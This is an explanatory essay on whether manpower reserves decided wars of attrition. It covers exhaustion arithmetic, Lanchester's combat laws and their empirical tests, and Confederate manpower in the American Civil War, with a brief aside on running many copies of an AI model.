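# Wars of attrition decided by manpower reserves

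## What does it mean to say that manpower reserves decided a war?

In a war of attrition, each side tries to wear the other down by inflicting losses faster than the enemy can replace them, rather than by a decisive battle or manoeuvre. The side with more people to draw on has an obvious advantage, and historians routinely use it to explain the Confederacy's defeat in the American Civil War (1861–65) and Germany's defeats in the First World War (1914–18) and the German–Soviet war (1941–45). In the usual account, the losers often fought better man for man but ran out of men first. Across wars in general, however, population is a poor guide to victory. China had roughly ten times as many people as Japan in 1894 and lost to it in less than nine months. Numbers may therefore explain less about these three wars than historians usually claim.

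The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists several kinds of theory that put numbers first. Some compare troops, population, economic output or military spending, and others use thresholds such as the 3-to-1 rule. Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) reports the usual version of that rule, in which an attacker needs three times the defender's troops at the point of attack, or one and a half times as many across the whole theatre. Political scientists who want a single figure for a state's power mostly use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, an index of six quantities. Three of the six are counts of people: total population, urban population and military personnel.

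Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, calls the standard measures of capability "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. He argues that by 1914 firepower had become so lethal that troops who moved in the open in large bodies died before their numbers could make a difference, and weapons have since become able to kill exposed troops from farther away. Only armies that have mastered cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and close cooperation between different arms survive long enough to use a numerical advantage. He concludes that superior numbers "can be decisive or almost irrelevant", depending on how the two sides fight. Beckley gives another reason to distrust head counts. He examined several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987 and found that, man for man, the army from the more developed economy regularly did better.

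These findings allow numbers a larger role than they seem to. Biddle studies operations, which are series of connected battles fought to a single plan, such as the German drive to the Channel in 1940. A state can lose most of the operations in a long war and still have an army when its enemy has none. Biddle also says that war outcomes depend on more than military power. Scholars disagree about the long wars in particular. Some statistical studies of international wars since 1816 find that population matters most, while one school of historians holds that wars between industrial coalitions are decided by the size of the economies. Biddle thinks that the handling of forces mattered more than either technology or material superiority, even in the two world wars. The general record is therefore a reason to doubt that manpower reserves decided the three famous cases, but it doesn't settle the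 question.

### The basic terms

Arguments about manpower go wrong most often because people use one word for several things. Six terms need fixed meanings.

- Attrition is wearing an enemy down by inflicting losses faster than he can replace them. An army that costs its enemy 20,000 men a month, when he can find only 15,000 replacements, is succeeding at it.
- A manpower reserve consists of the people a state could still put into uniform, including those who reach military age each year. A Southern boy of fifteen in 1861 was part of the Confederacy's reserve for 1864.
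- The mobilization rate is the share of a population that has entered the armed forces, by choice or by conscription. For the Soviet Union in 1941–45, *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* puts it at about 17.5 per cent.
- An irrecoverable loss is a soldier who will not return to duty because he is dead, missing, captured or disabled. A prisoner counts as one; a man who spends six weeks in hospital and rejoins his company does not.
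- The replacement rate is the number of soldiers who reach the fighting force in a given period, both new recruits and recovered wounded. If 10,000 recruits and 5,000 convalescents arrive in a month, the rate is 15,000 a month.
- The exchange ratio is the losses of the more populous side divided by those of the less populous side over the same period. If the larger country loses 30,000 men and the smaller one 20,000, the ratio is 1.5.

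The highest exchange ratio the larger country can sustain without running out of men first depends on the size of the two reserves and how fast each refills.

### Why casualty totals mislead

The casualty figures in newspapers and many histories count the dead and wounded together. They are the wrong measure for a contest of reserves because many of the wounded return to service.

Casualty totals can greatly overstate the drain on an army's manpower, as the Soviet figures show. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, about 34.5 million people served in the Soviet forces during the war, and 11.9 million of them became irrecoverable losses. HistoryNet's review of the standard compilation of Soviet losses adds that military doctors treated 14.3 million wounded. Subtracting these roughly 26 million casualties from the 34.5 million would leave about 8 million soldiers. But only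 21.7 million people left the forces for any reason, so nearly 13 million remained in service. The casualty total therefore overstates the drain by more than four million people, even though the 21.7 million includes departures unrelated to enemy fire. Much of the gap consists of wounded soldiers who returned to their units, and a soldier wounded twice can be counted twice among the treated.

Casualty totals can make the side that is losing more men permanently appear to be getting the better of the fighting. Suppose the larger side loses 30,000 men in a month: 8,000 dead, 2,000 captured and 20,000 wounded, of whom 15,000 recover and return. Its irrecoverable losses are 15,000. The smaller side loses 20,000, but 4,000 of these are dead, 12,000 are captured and 4,000 are wounded, of whom 3,000 return. Its irrecoverable losses are 17,000. The ratio of the larger side's losses to the smaller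 side's is 1.5 if all casualties are counted, but just under 0.9 if only irrecoverable losses are counted. The smaller army is therefore losing more men permanently, despite having fewer to begin with.

Temporary losses can lose a battle even if they hardly touch the reserve, because a wounded man who returns after five months cannot fight in the meantime. Armies also define irrecoverable losses differently. HistoryNet describes the Soviet category as soldiers killed, dead of wounds or missing, while *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* also mentions deaths from disease and prisoners of war. Neither description includes men permanently disabled by wounds, although the army has lost them too. The Soviet totals are disputed, and the full figure of 11,944,100 is much more precise than the chaotic records of 1941 can support.

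### Four ways of counting men

"They had more men" can refer to the total population, the men of military age, the men the state mobilized over the whole war, or the men at the front on a given day. These figures differ by a factor of ten or more, so a comparison is valid only if it uses the same measure for both sides.

In the table below, the Soviet population and the total number of Soviets mobilized come from *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. The counts of riflemen in November 1918 are US War Department figures printed in *The Spectator* (1919). The 4.8 million Americans in the Allied total come from USGenNet's *Let's Look at the Record*, a summary of US Army statistics. The remaining figures are rounded, like those in general histories. For the German–Soviet war, the number of men of military age is a rough estimate, one fifth of the population.

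| | Civil War: Union / Confederacy | First World War: France, Britain and the US / Germany | German–Soviet war: Soviet Union / Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 22 million / 9 million | 185 million / 67 million | 197 million / 80 million |
| Men of military age | 4 million / 1 million (white men) | 45 million / 16 million | 40 million / 16 million |
| Mobilized over the whole war | 2.1 million / 0.9 million | 19 million / 13 million | 34.5 million / 17–18 million (all fronts) |
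| At the front | 620,000 / 200,000 (present with their units, January 1865) | 1.49 million / 0.87 million (riflemen in the west, 1 November 1918) | 6.5 million / 3 million (mid-1943) |

The Confederacy is the clearest example of how much the choice of measure matters, because accurate figures can make its odds look either bearable or hopeless. By population, the Union outnumbered it about 2.4 to 1. But about 3.5 million of the Confederacy's 9 million people were enslaved, and its government refused to arm them until the last weeks of the war, so among men it was willing to enlist, the disadvantage was closer to 4 to 1. It enlisted most of those men, while the Union enlisted only about half of its own, so the ratio among men who served was a little over 2 to 1. This ratio is uncertain because estimates of Confederate enlistment range from about 750,000 to more than a million. By January 1865,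 the Union had about three times as many soldiers present with their units.

The First World War column does not show how the balance shifted during 1918. On 1 April, according to The Spectator, the Germans had 1,569,000 riflemen on the Western Front and the Allies 1,246,000. Seven months later the Allies had 1,485,000 and the Germans 866,000. The populations behind the two armies had barely changed, but the number of trained men each side could deliver to the line had. That number depends on force generation, the slow work of raising, training and equipping new units and replacements. According to USGenNet, Britain needed three years to build up a force of two million men in France, and the United States needed half that time. Even then, the two million Americans in France were fewer than half of the 4.8 million who served.

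Germany mobilized more men in 1941–45 than it had men of military age, because the count of military-age men is taken at one point in time, whereas mobilization continues for years. During those years new classes of eighteen-year-olds become eligible, and a desperate government takes boys and men it would once have rejected. Reserves can also shrink without casualties, as the Soviet reserve did when the German advance of 1941 put tens of millions of Soviet people under occupation.

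The Soviet Union put far more people into uniform than any enemy it faced, but it had a larger population and did not have to mobilize as large a share of it as Germany did. Germany mobilized about 19 per cent of its population in the First World War and over 20 per cent in the Second. The table therefore does not support the claim in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* that the Soviet mobilization rate was probably the highest in modern history.

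### Three tests

A bigger country can win a war without winning it because it is bigger. To say that manpower reserves decided the war is to claim more than that, and the claim stands or falls on three questions:

1. Was the loser's army shrinking for want of men?
2. Was that shortage the constraint that mattered most?
3. Would the winner probably have failed with only the loser's numbers?

It is easy to establish whether an army was shrinking if someone kept count. German rifle strength in the west fell by nearly half in five months, from 1,639,000 on 1 June 1918 to 866,000 on 1 November. The Spectator took the figures as proof of its "old metaphor of the tug-of-war", in which the side with more weight on the rope wins in the end. It is harder to show that the army shrank "for want of men". Rifle strength fell by 227,000 in June and by nearly half a million in September and October, with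 only a small fall in between. A failing supply of recruits could have contributed to both declines, but influenza could also have contributed to the first and mass surrender to the second. Separating these causes requires the replacement rate and some idea of how many men were still available at home, as well as a count of rifles.

How much a shortage of men mattered depends on what else was running out. Suppose the loser had found another half million men in its last year. Men were the critical shortage if it could have armed, fed and moved them, and if they would have kept its army in the field. Something else was scarcer if they would only have been more people to feed in a country already short of bread, or more infantry for an army without fuel and shells. Biddle's work adds another possibility, that an army which exposes its soldiers needlessly will lose the extra half million as it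 lost the others because its tactics are poor. Most shortages of soldiers are also partly a choice. A government that cannot fill its battalions usually has able-bodied men in mines, factories and fields, and has decided that it needs them there.

The last question is how the winner would have fared with only the loser's manpower, if each side had kept the same weapons, allies and factories. Nobody can observe this, and it is hard to judge because large states tend to bring more to a war than men. The Union had most of the country's industry as well as most of its people, and if Beckley is right that economic development makes soldiers more effective, a Union army of Confederate size would still have had considerable advantages. The German–Soviet war is a better test because the poorer side won. Soviet turnover of 21.7 million was larger than the total number of men Germany put into uniform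 on all fronts. A Soviet Union with Germany's manpower, losing people at that pace, would have had no army left well before 1945. With fewer soldiers, it might have spent them more carefully, which is why the question includes the word "probably".

An army can dwindle for lack of men while fighting an enemy that would have won with half its divisions. The shortage then explains how the army lost, but it does not show that the enemy needed a larger population to win.

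### Why people now ask this about AI

Military manpower has always been slow to produce because a soldier takes some eighteen years to grow up and then months to train. The question of numbers now comes up for artificial intelligence because many copies, or running instances, of one trained model can run at the same time. Whoever holds the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, can run it on suitable hardware. Starting another copy requires no new training, only the weights and some free compute, meaning chips and the power to run them. Compute limits how many copies can run at once, so the reserve behind a force of such systems would consist largely of chips and electricity.

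## How does the arithmetic of attrition work?

Three quantities determine how long a state can go on replacing its losses: the manpower reserve it starts with (R), the number of people who reach military age each year (g), and its irrecoverable losses each year (L). If L is no larger than g, the reserve never runs out. If L is larger, the reserve shrinks by L − g every year and lasts

T = R / (L − g) years.

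A small state with a reserve of 3 million men and a yearly intake of 400,000 that loses 1 million men a year would see its reserve shrink by 600,000 a year and run out in five years. Suppose its enemy is three times as large, with a reserve of 9 million and a yearly intake of 1.2 million. How long the enemy lasts depends on the exchange ratio.

| Exchange ratio | Larger side's yearly losses | Yearly fall in its reserve | Its reserve lasts |
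|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 million | none | indefinitely |
| 2 | 2 million | 0.8 million | 11.25 years |
| 3 | 3 million | 1.8 million | 5 years |
| 4 | 4 million | 2.8 million | about 3.2 years |

The break-even exchange ratio is the ratio of losses at which both sides would run out of men at the same time. Here, the larger state is three times the size of its enemy, and the break-even ratio is 3. If the larger state loses two men for every one the enemy loses, it still has more than half its reserve when the enemy's is gone. If it loses four for every one, it runs out almost two years before the enemy does.

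The break-even ratio matches the ratio of populations in this example only because the larger state has three times as much of everything. The general formula is

break-even ratio = [g₁ + (R₁/R₂) × (L₂ − g₂)] / L₂,

where 1 marks the larger state and 2 the smaller. Suppose that birth rates in the larger state fell a generation ago, so that only 600,000 people come of age each year instead of 1.2 million. The break-even ratio drops to 2.4. If the fighting is also half as intense, and the small state loses 500,000 men a year instead of a million, it drops to 1.8. The slower the war, the more it depends on yearly intake and the less on the reserve at the outset.

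When losses are close to intake, a small change in losses can greatly change how long the reserve lasts. If the small state could cut its losses from 1 million a year to 700,000, its reserve would last ten years instead of five, and at 500,000 it would last thirty. An army may therefore gain more from slowing the war down, if it can, than from any improvement in the exchange ratio.

When the small state's reserve runs out, its army is still at full strength. The army begins to shrink only after that, by 600,000 men a year if losses continue at the same rate.

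This arithmetic doesn't matter if the war ends in its first year. After twelve months at an exchange ratio of 4, the worst in the table, the larger state still has 6.2 million men in reserve and the smaller one 2.4 million. Neither is close to running out, so the outcome depends on the troops who were trained and equipped when the war began. Japan defeated China in 1894–95 far too quickly for the size of China's population to help.

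### Lanchester's two laws

So far the exchange ratio has been a given, but it might depend on the size of the armies, since a larger army can do more shooting. The British engineer Lanchester (1916) tried to work out how in *Aircraft in Warfare*, because he wanted to show why commanders should concentrate their forces. His argument begins with a contrast between ancient and modern weapons.

In a battle with swords, a man usually fights one opponent at a time. If a general brings twice as many men, the extra men wait behind the line because they cannot reach the enemy. With rifles, everyone within range can fire at once, and several men can fire at the same target. Doubling a force then doubles the fire it delivers and halves each man's share of the enemy's fire.

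To put this into equations, let x be the number of fighters in the larger force and y the number in the smaller. Each fighter in the smaller force disables a enemies a day, and each fighter in the larger force disables b. If everyone can aim at a target, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = ay/bx, or bx dx = ay dy, and integrating both sides gives

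bx² − ay² = constant.

Under the square law, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, and the side that starts with the larger product wins a fight to the finish. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives the number of survivors, which in this notation is √(x² − (a/b)y²) if the larger force wins. When 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 of equal quality, about 1,732 of the larger force survive. To match a force twice its size, the smaller force needs fighters four times as effective.

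Lanchester's machine-gun example shows why quality counts for less than one would expect. If a machine-gunner can do as much damage as sixteen riflemen, Lanchester calculated that it would take 250 machine-gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 one gets by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. With only 250 men to aim at, the enemy concentrates on each of them the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so each lasts a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

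The linear law applies when fighters cannot concentrate their fire. Artillery shelling a wood without seeing anyone in it will hit more men if there are more men in the wood, so losses depend on the size of both forces:

dx/dt = −axy

dy/dt = −bxy

Dividing one by the other now gives dx/dy = a/b, and therefore

bx − ay = constant.

The constants a and b now measure the damage per fighter for each enemy in the target area. A force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. When 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 equally effective ones, 1,000 of the larger force survive, and the smaller force needs only twice the effectiveness per fighter to match the larger one. Sword fights give the same result, because equal numbers are in contact on both sides and the losses stay in a fixed proportion.

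Under the linear law, the exchange ratio stays at a/b however many men either side has. The table above also keeps the ratio fixed, so it is in effect a linear-law calculation. Under the square law, the exchange ratio is (a/b) × (y/x), which improves for the larger side as its numerical advantage grows. In the fight between 2,000 and 1,000 equal fighters, the ratio starts at 0.5 and averages about 0.27. If the square law held for whole wars, a large population would give a state more men to lose and, if it could get them to the front together, reduce the number it lost for each enemy loss.

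MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, adds a complication that favours small, well-armed forces. If a few very effective fighters face a mass of poorly armed ones who can't make full use of their numbers, the early stages may follow something closer to the linear law, even though everyone is aiming. The small force has more targets than it can deal with, and the large force gains little from its size. Analysts can also use the equations for uncrewed weapons, because they don't require the fighters to be people.

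### Adding replacements

Lanchester's forces fight with whoever is there at the start. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, added a term for new arrivals, so that the first equation of the square law becomes

dx/dt = P − ay,

where P is the number of men who join the force each day. The same change to the other equation lets both sides receive replacements.

The new term can reverse the result. Suppose that every soldier on either side disables one enemy every hundred days. Without replacements, 1,000 men facing 2,000 last about 55 days. If the smaller force instead receives 12 new men a day and the larger force none, the smaller force shrinks to 600 men by about day 110. By then the larger force is down to 1,200 and can disable only 12 men a day, as many as arrive. After that the smaller force grows, and around day 254 it disables the last enemy soldier. By that point it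 has lost about 2,700 men, and the enemy has lost 2,000.

The smaller force loses if it gets fewer than 10 replacements a day and eventually wins if it gets more, as long as neither army breaks and the new men fight as well as the old. Steady replacements can therefore overcome a two-to-one disadvantage in a long enough fight, even when the square law favours the larger force.

### Tests against real battles

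Theorists have had much more success developing the equations than confirming them. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) cites a count of more than 700 theoretical developments over some ninety years, but no successful validation for a complex land battle. A proper test needs daily figures for the strength and losses of both armies, which *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) describes as very rare.

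Engel's test of the square law on Iwo Jima is the best-known success. In February and March 1945, American forces took the island in 36 days from a Japanese garrison of about 21,500. They began with 54,000 men and soon added another 19,000. Engel compared the law's predictions with the daily number of Americans still in action and judged by eye that they fitted well. His estimates imply that each Japanese soldier disabled Americans about five times as fast as each American disabled Japanese. But the first 54,000 Americans alone outnumbered the garrison by 2.5 to 1, and under the square law the Japanese would have needed to be more than six times as effective to offset that.

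Stymfal (2022) repeated the test in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Engel's version of the square law scored 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit. The linear law scored 0.903. A logarithmic law, in which a force's losses depend only on its own size, as they might in an epidemic, scored 0.941.

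These scores are less impressive than they look. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, only the number at the start and the near-total destruction at the end, so a model can assume almost any path between the two. Stymfal found a wide range of other equations that scored above 0.99. The scores also measure how well a model tracks American strength, which changed most when reinforcements arrived, and Stymfal fed those reinforcements into every model. Iwo Jima was also a very unusual battle, because the garrison fought to the death, the Americans attacked throughout, and neither side had room for a decisive manoeuvre.

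Larger battles have given much worse results. Bracken studied ten days of fighting in the Ardennes campaign, which comprised the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied response. He combined men, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery into a single weighted measure of strength, and found more support for the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. According to Stymfal, in Fricker's best-fitting equation an army's losses depended on its own numbers and not on the enemy's.

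In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) added the Battle of Kursk, which German and Soviet armies fought in July 1943. They found that no basic law fitted well or consistently fitted better than the others. The table combines Stymfal's scores for Iwo Jima with scores that Pincombe and colleagues collected for the other two battles. The Iwo Jima scores measure the fit to troop strength, which is easier to fit than losses.

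| Battle and measure of strength | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops in action | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ardennes, men and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Ardennes, soldiers only | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Kursk, all forces | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only troops fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

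The last row comes from later work by Lucas and Dinges, who counted only the units actually in combat. They also split the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal, and the scores of all three laws rose to about 0.8. But assuming average losses for each phase, without considering the size of the forces, also gave 0.8, so knowing who was attacking and what they were attacking was as useful as any of the equations.

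Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk the Soviets lost more men for each German lost on days when the Soviet numerical advantage was greater. The square law predicts the opposite. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected the hardest fighting, in which case large numbers and heavy losses would occur together without one causing the other. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

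The amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was almost unrelated to the number of Germans in the battle. But multiplying that amount by the number of Soviet soldiers gave a figure that closely tracked Soviet losses, with a correlation of 0.89. The linear law would predict this if German strength were measured in bullets instead of men. A head count may therefore be a poor measure of how much damage an army can do.

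The square law also fits poorly across broader collections of battles. An essay in Roads to the Great War (2018) concludes that very few land battles behaved as the law predicts, and that the linear law fit better, but still not well. MacKay reports that Hartley fitted a more general equation to a range of battles. The result implies that fighting strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7, compared with 1 under the linear law and 2 under the square law. On that estimate, a force facing twice its number needs fighters only about 1.6 times as effective to match it.

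MacKay expects poor fits because the equations describe constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and armies in that situation seldom keep good records. The well-documented battles tend to be strings of smaller actions, in which much of each army is out of range or waiting its turn. Stymfal notes that even on Iwo Jima, the Americans had no room for more men at the northern front in the first days.

The failure of the square law removes only one of the two advantages that a large population might bring in a war of reserves. There is little evidence that superior numbers make an army much more deadly man for man, but a larger reserve still lets a state absorb more losses. The exhaustion formula shows this without a theory of combat, because it can use the losses that armies actually suffered.

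### What the equations leave out

In both of Lanchester's laws, the fighting continues until one side has nobody left. Real armies usually retreat, surrender or fall apart well before that, sometimes while their governments still have plenty of men to call up. Lanchester knew he was simplifying. One of his examples assumes that the losers stand their ground to the last man, and he thought that trying to put morale and training into an equation was like trying to judge a wine by its weight.

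The equations also treat every replacement as equal to the man he replaces and keep each side's effectiveness constant. Both assumptions are unreliable in a long war, because recruits with a few weeks' training replace experienced soldiers who die, and armies that began badly learn from their enemies or receive better weapons. Effectiveness can change even within a single battle. Stymfal estimated that the rate at which each Japanese soldier disabled Americans fell over the 36 days on Iwo Jima.

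Changes of this kind can decide which side runs out first. In the example at the start of the section, if the smaller state inflicts four losses for every one it suffers, the larger state exhausts its reserve in 3.2 years and loses. But suppose the smaller state has used up its best troops after two years, and the ratio falls to 2. The larger state then has 3.4 million men in reserve and loses a net 800,000 a year, so its reserve lasts a little over six years from the start of the war. The smaller state still runs out after five years and loses, although a projection from the first two years would have shown it winning.

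## Did superior numbers defeat the Confederacy?

In 1860 the Union had about 22.3 million people and the Confederacy 9.1 million, about 3.5 million of them enslaved. Both governments began by recruiting only white men, and the gap in white population was wider. Tebault's *The War of Secession (1861-5)* gives 4.56 million men of military age for the Union and 1.06 million for the Confederacy. Tebault spoke for the Confederate veterans' association and wanted to show that the South was heavily outnumbered, but Northern writers who disputed most Southern figures also started from about a million Confederate men. If the yearly intake of men was in the same proportion, the break-even exchange ratio was a little over 4 Union losses per Confederate loss.

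The Union never lost close to four men for every man the Confederacy lost, so in theory the Confederacy was bound to run out of men first if the war went on long enough. It is harder to establish whether it did run out before something else failed, because nobody knows how many men it had used.

### How many Confederates were there?

The Union total is fairly secure. The War Department counted 2,778,304 enlistments, about 543,000 of them re-enlistments, according to figures reprinted in *The Numerical Strength of the Confederate Army* (McKim, 1912). That leaves about 2.2 million individuals. For the Confederacy, a National Park Service summary quoted on CivilWarTalk gives 750,000 to 1,227,890 enlistments. Many Confederate records disappeared during the war, and the writers who tried to estimate the missing numbers often had a reputation to defend.

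Charles Francis Adams, a Union veteran and historian, estimated from the census that the Confederacy had 1,277,000 soldiers. He started with 1,000,000 white men aged 18 to 45, then added 300,000 older men and boys whom he thought the Confederate draft covered and 150,000 boys who turned sixteen during the war. He subtracted a fifth of that total for exemptions and added 117,000 volunteers from the border states, the slave states that had not seceded. Thomas Livermore, a Union colonel whose *Numbers and Losses in the Civil War* (1901) is still a standard source, also thought the usual Southern figure was much too low.

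McKim, a clergyman who had served as a lieutenant in Lee's army, defended the figure of 600,000 for the Confederate army. He noted that the draft never covered ages 16 to 60, as Adams had assumed, but at its widest only 17 to 50. By May 1862 Union armies occupied about a quarter of Confederate territory, where no conscription officer could work. Livermore had assumed that almost everyone who joined in 1861 stayed until the end, so few men could be counted twice. McKim answered with examples of regiments that had re-enlisted, including the 8th Alabama, in which all but one man did so in January 1864.

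These are good reasons to reject 1.28 million, but McKim's own figure is too low. In one of his estimates, he multiplied the number of Confederate regiments by their average size, using 840 men for an infantry regiment. He took that average from the official minimum and maximum for new regiments, so he left out most of the recruits who later replaced the dead and sick. He also wanted to count only men "serving with the colors", and acknowledged that total enrolment might have reached 700,000. A total between 750,000 and a million fits the evidence better than either man's figure.

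If only 600,000 men served, as the low Southern estimate holds, the Confederacy left several hundred thousand others out of its army and can't have run out of manpower. Adams, a Union veteran, noticed this and thought the estimate insulted the people it was supposed to honour. McKim, a Confederate veteran, replied that the other men were sick, disloyal, under occupation or needed in civilian work.

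### Where the soldiers came from

Most Confederate soldiers joined early in the war. By March 1862 the army had about 340,000 men, including organized militia. The government introduced conscription for men aged 18 to 35 that April, raised the upper age limit to 45 in September, and extended the range to 17–50 in February 1864. The April law also kept twelve-month volunteers in service, and without it much of the army could have gone home that spring.

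The draft brought in far fewer new men than the first rush of volunteering. From February 1862 to February 1865, the Conscription Bureau reported 81,993 conscripts and 76,206 volunteers, almost all from east of the Mississippi. Even if McKim is right to add 120,000 men for the west and elsewhere, the Confederacy gained only about 93,000 new recruits a year.

The Union began conscription in 1863 and relied on it less than the Confederacy did, according to a lecture by the Civil War historian James McPherson (Princeton Alumni Weekly, 1988). Many of the Union's 1861 volunteers had enlisted for three years, and in 1864 the army had to persuade them to stay, while the Confederacy required its own to stay. The total number who served therefore exaggerates the Union's advantage at any one time.

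Livermore counted 494,000 foreign-born men in the Union army, more than a fifth of the total. Many had lived in the North before the war, so they were already part of its larger population. White men who crossed the sectional line made little difference to the balance. About 90,000 left Union slave states to fight for the Confederacy, and a similar number went the other way, according to a 2002 essay in The New York Review of Books.

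Prisoners were a possible source of trained replacements until the two governments stopped exchanging them. The governments had agreed on exchanges in 1862, but the system broke down in 1863, largely because the Confederacy refused to treat Black soldiers as prisoners of war. Grant, who took command of all the Union armies in March 1864, refused to resume exchanges for most of that year. He knew Union prisoners would suffer for it, but expected any Confederate he released to return to the fighting. Equal exchanges would have helped the Confederacy more because its army was smaller. At the strengths of January 1865, returning 50,000 men to each side would have enlarged the Union force in the field by 8 per cent and the Confederate force by 25 per cent. McKim puts the number of Confederates in Union prisons at the end of the war at 98,000.

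### Why Black enlistment counted twice

Slavery allowed the Confederacy to put an unusually large share of its white men into uniform, because enslaved people did most of the work at home. McPherson estimates that about three quarters of white men of military age served, compared with about half in the North. Enslaved men who escaped and joined the Union army added to its numbers and also reduced the labor force that allowed so many white Southerners to serve.

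Suppose that 1,000 enslaved people leave a district in Mississippi and 500 of them enlist in the Union army. If 100 white men then stay home to grow food or guard the people who remain, the Confederate army is 100 men smaller than it would have been, and the difference in size between the two armies has shifted by 600 in the Union's favor.

Livermore counts 186,017 Black soldiers, about 8 per cent of the men who served the Union. More than half came from Confederate states, so their enlistment strengthened the Union and also deprived the Confederacy of manpower. Free men from states such as Ohio or Pennsylvania added to Union strength without a matching Confederate loss. Most Black soldiers joined from 1863 onwards, when white volunteers were becoming scarce. Other Black people worked for the army without enlisting, and the historian William Freehling puts the total of soldiers and labourers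 at 300,000.

Enslaved people could seldom escape in large numbers until a Union army came close. The Union therefore gained their manpower partly by winning, and each advance made it easier to find men for the next. The Confederacy was short of soldiers partly because it was fighting to preserve slavery and would not arm the people it enslaved.

### Counting the dead

For more than a century, the standard estimate of Civil War deaths was about 620,000, with 360,000 Union and 258,000 Confederate. The Confederate figure was little better than a guess. Livermore took an incomplete count of 94,000 battle deaths and added 164,000 deaths from disease and accident, assuming that these killed Confederates at the same rate as Union soldiers. *A Census-Based Count of the Civil War Dead* (Hacker 2011) gives reasons to expect a higher Confederate rate. More Confederates came from isolated farms and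 had no immunity to the diseases of crowded camps, and they had less food, clothing and medicine.

Hacker used samples of the 1850–80 censuses rather than military records. He compared the survival of native-born white men with that of women, and attributed the unusual loss of men between 1860 and 1870 to the war. After adjusting for immigrants and Black soldiers, he estimated about 750,000 deaths, with a probable range of 650,000 to 850,000. He could not divide them between the two armies because too many people had moved between regions.

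Barceló, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records*, repeated the calculation with complete census returns instead of a 1 per cent sample and got 698,000 deaths. They also followed individuals from one census to the next to allow for migration, which let them estimate that the Confederacy lost nearly 300,000 men and the Union more than 400,000. In the core Confederate states the war killed about 13 per cent of native-born white males aged 5 to 44 in 1860, compared with 5 per cent in the core Northern states.

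For the manpower argument, the split of deaths between the two sides matters more than the lower national total. The Union lost about 1.3 men for each Confederate death on the new figures and 1.4 on the old ones. Both are far below the break-even ratio of about 4. But the new figures raise Confederate deaths from the equivalent of 24 per cent of the original pool of military-age white men to about 28 per cent, which makes exhaustion more plausible.

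The new estimate also weakens McKim's case. He reached his total of about 613,000 by adding up the men who left the Confederate army in any way, including some 200,000 who died. With nearly 300,000 deaths, the same sum would come to about 700,000. The true correction is somewhat smaller, because the census estimates include men killed in guerrilla fighting and veterans who died after the war, whom McKim had already counted as surrendered or discharged. Neither census study can show how many men the Confederacy still had in 1865, or when it lost the others.

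### Grant's campaign of 1864

In May 1864 Grant crossed the Rapidan river in Virginia to attack Lee's army, and the two armies fought almost continuously for about forty days. Jubal Early, one of Lee's generals, later described Grant's plan as constant hammering until "mere attrition" destroyed the Confederates. Rhea (2014), in *The Overland Campaign of 1864*, sees more skill in the plan. Grant combined direct attacks with repeated attempts to move around Lee's flank.

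Early also claimed that Lee had begun with fewer than 50,000 men. Alfred Young spent ten years checking this against service records, clothing issues, hospital lists and the casualty lists in Southern newspapers. *Lee's Army in the Overland Campaign* (West, 2013) reports that Young found Lee had 66,000 men at the start and lost about 33,500. The table combines Young's count with the Union losses in NPS History's *Civil War Series*, which puts those losses at 45 per cent of Grant's original force.

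| | Grant | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Men at the start | about 122,000 | 66,000 |
| Killed, wounded, captured and missing | 55,000 | 33,500 |
| Losses as a share of the starting force | 45% | 51% |
| Reinforcements | tens of thousands | 32,000 |

Grant lost 1.6 men for each man Lee lost. He started with about 1.85 times as many, so without reinforcements Lee's army would have run out slightly sooner. That advantage shrank as the campaign went on. From 22 May to 15 June, Grant lost nearly 18,000 men and Lee just over 7,000, a ratio of about 2.5. If losses had continued at that rate and neither side had received replacements, Grant's army would have run out first. These figures include wounded men who later returned, so they measure the pressure on the two armies better than the permanent drain on either population.

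Young's figures imply that 32,000 men joined Lee during the Overland Campaign of 1864, almost as many as he lost. Phifer likewise puts Lee's strength at 64,000 in late May, after a month in which he had lost 25,500. These figures conflict with the usual account, that Grant could replace his losses and Lee could not. Teaching American History's *The Virginia Overland Campaign of 1864*, for example, says Lee could not replace the 12,000 men he lost in the first battle, in the Wilderness.

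Lee could not keep finding replacements in this way. Some of the arrivals were recruits or men returning from hospital, but others were existing units from the Carolinas, western Virginia and the area around Petersburg. Moving those units to Lee left fewer troops elsewhere and did not enlarge the Confederate army as a whole. The replacements kept Lee's army close to its original size, but they were poor substitutes for the men he had lost, and the army became weaker. Dunkerly (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that the newly arrived units had little campaign experience, that the loss of officers made regiments harder to run, and that morale began to waver in some of them.

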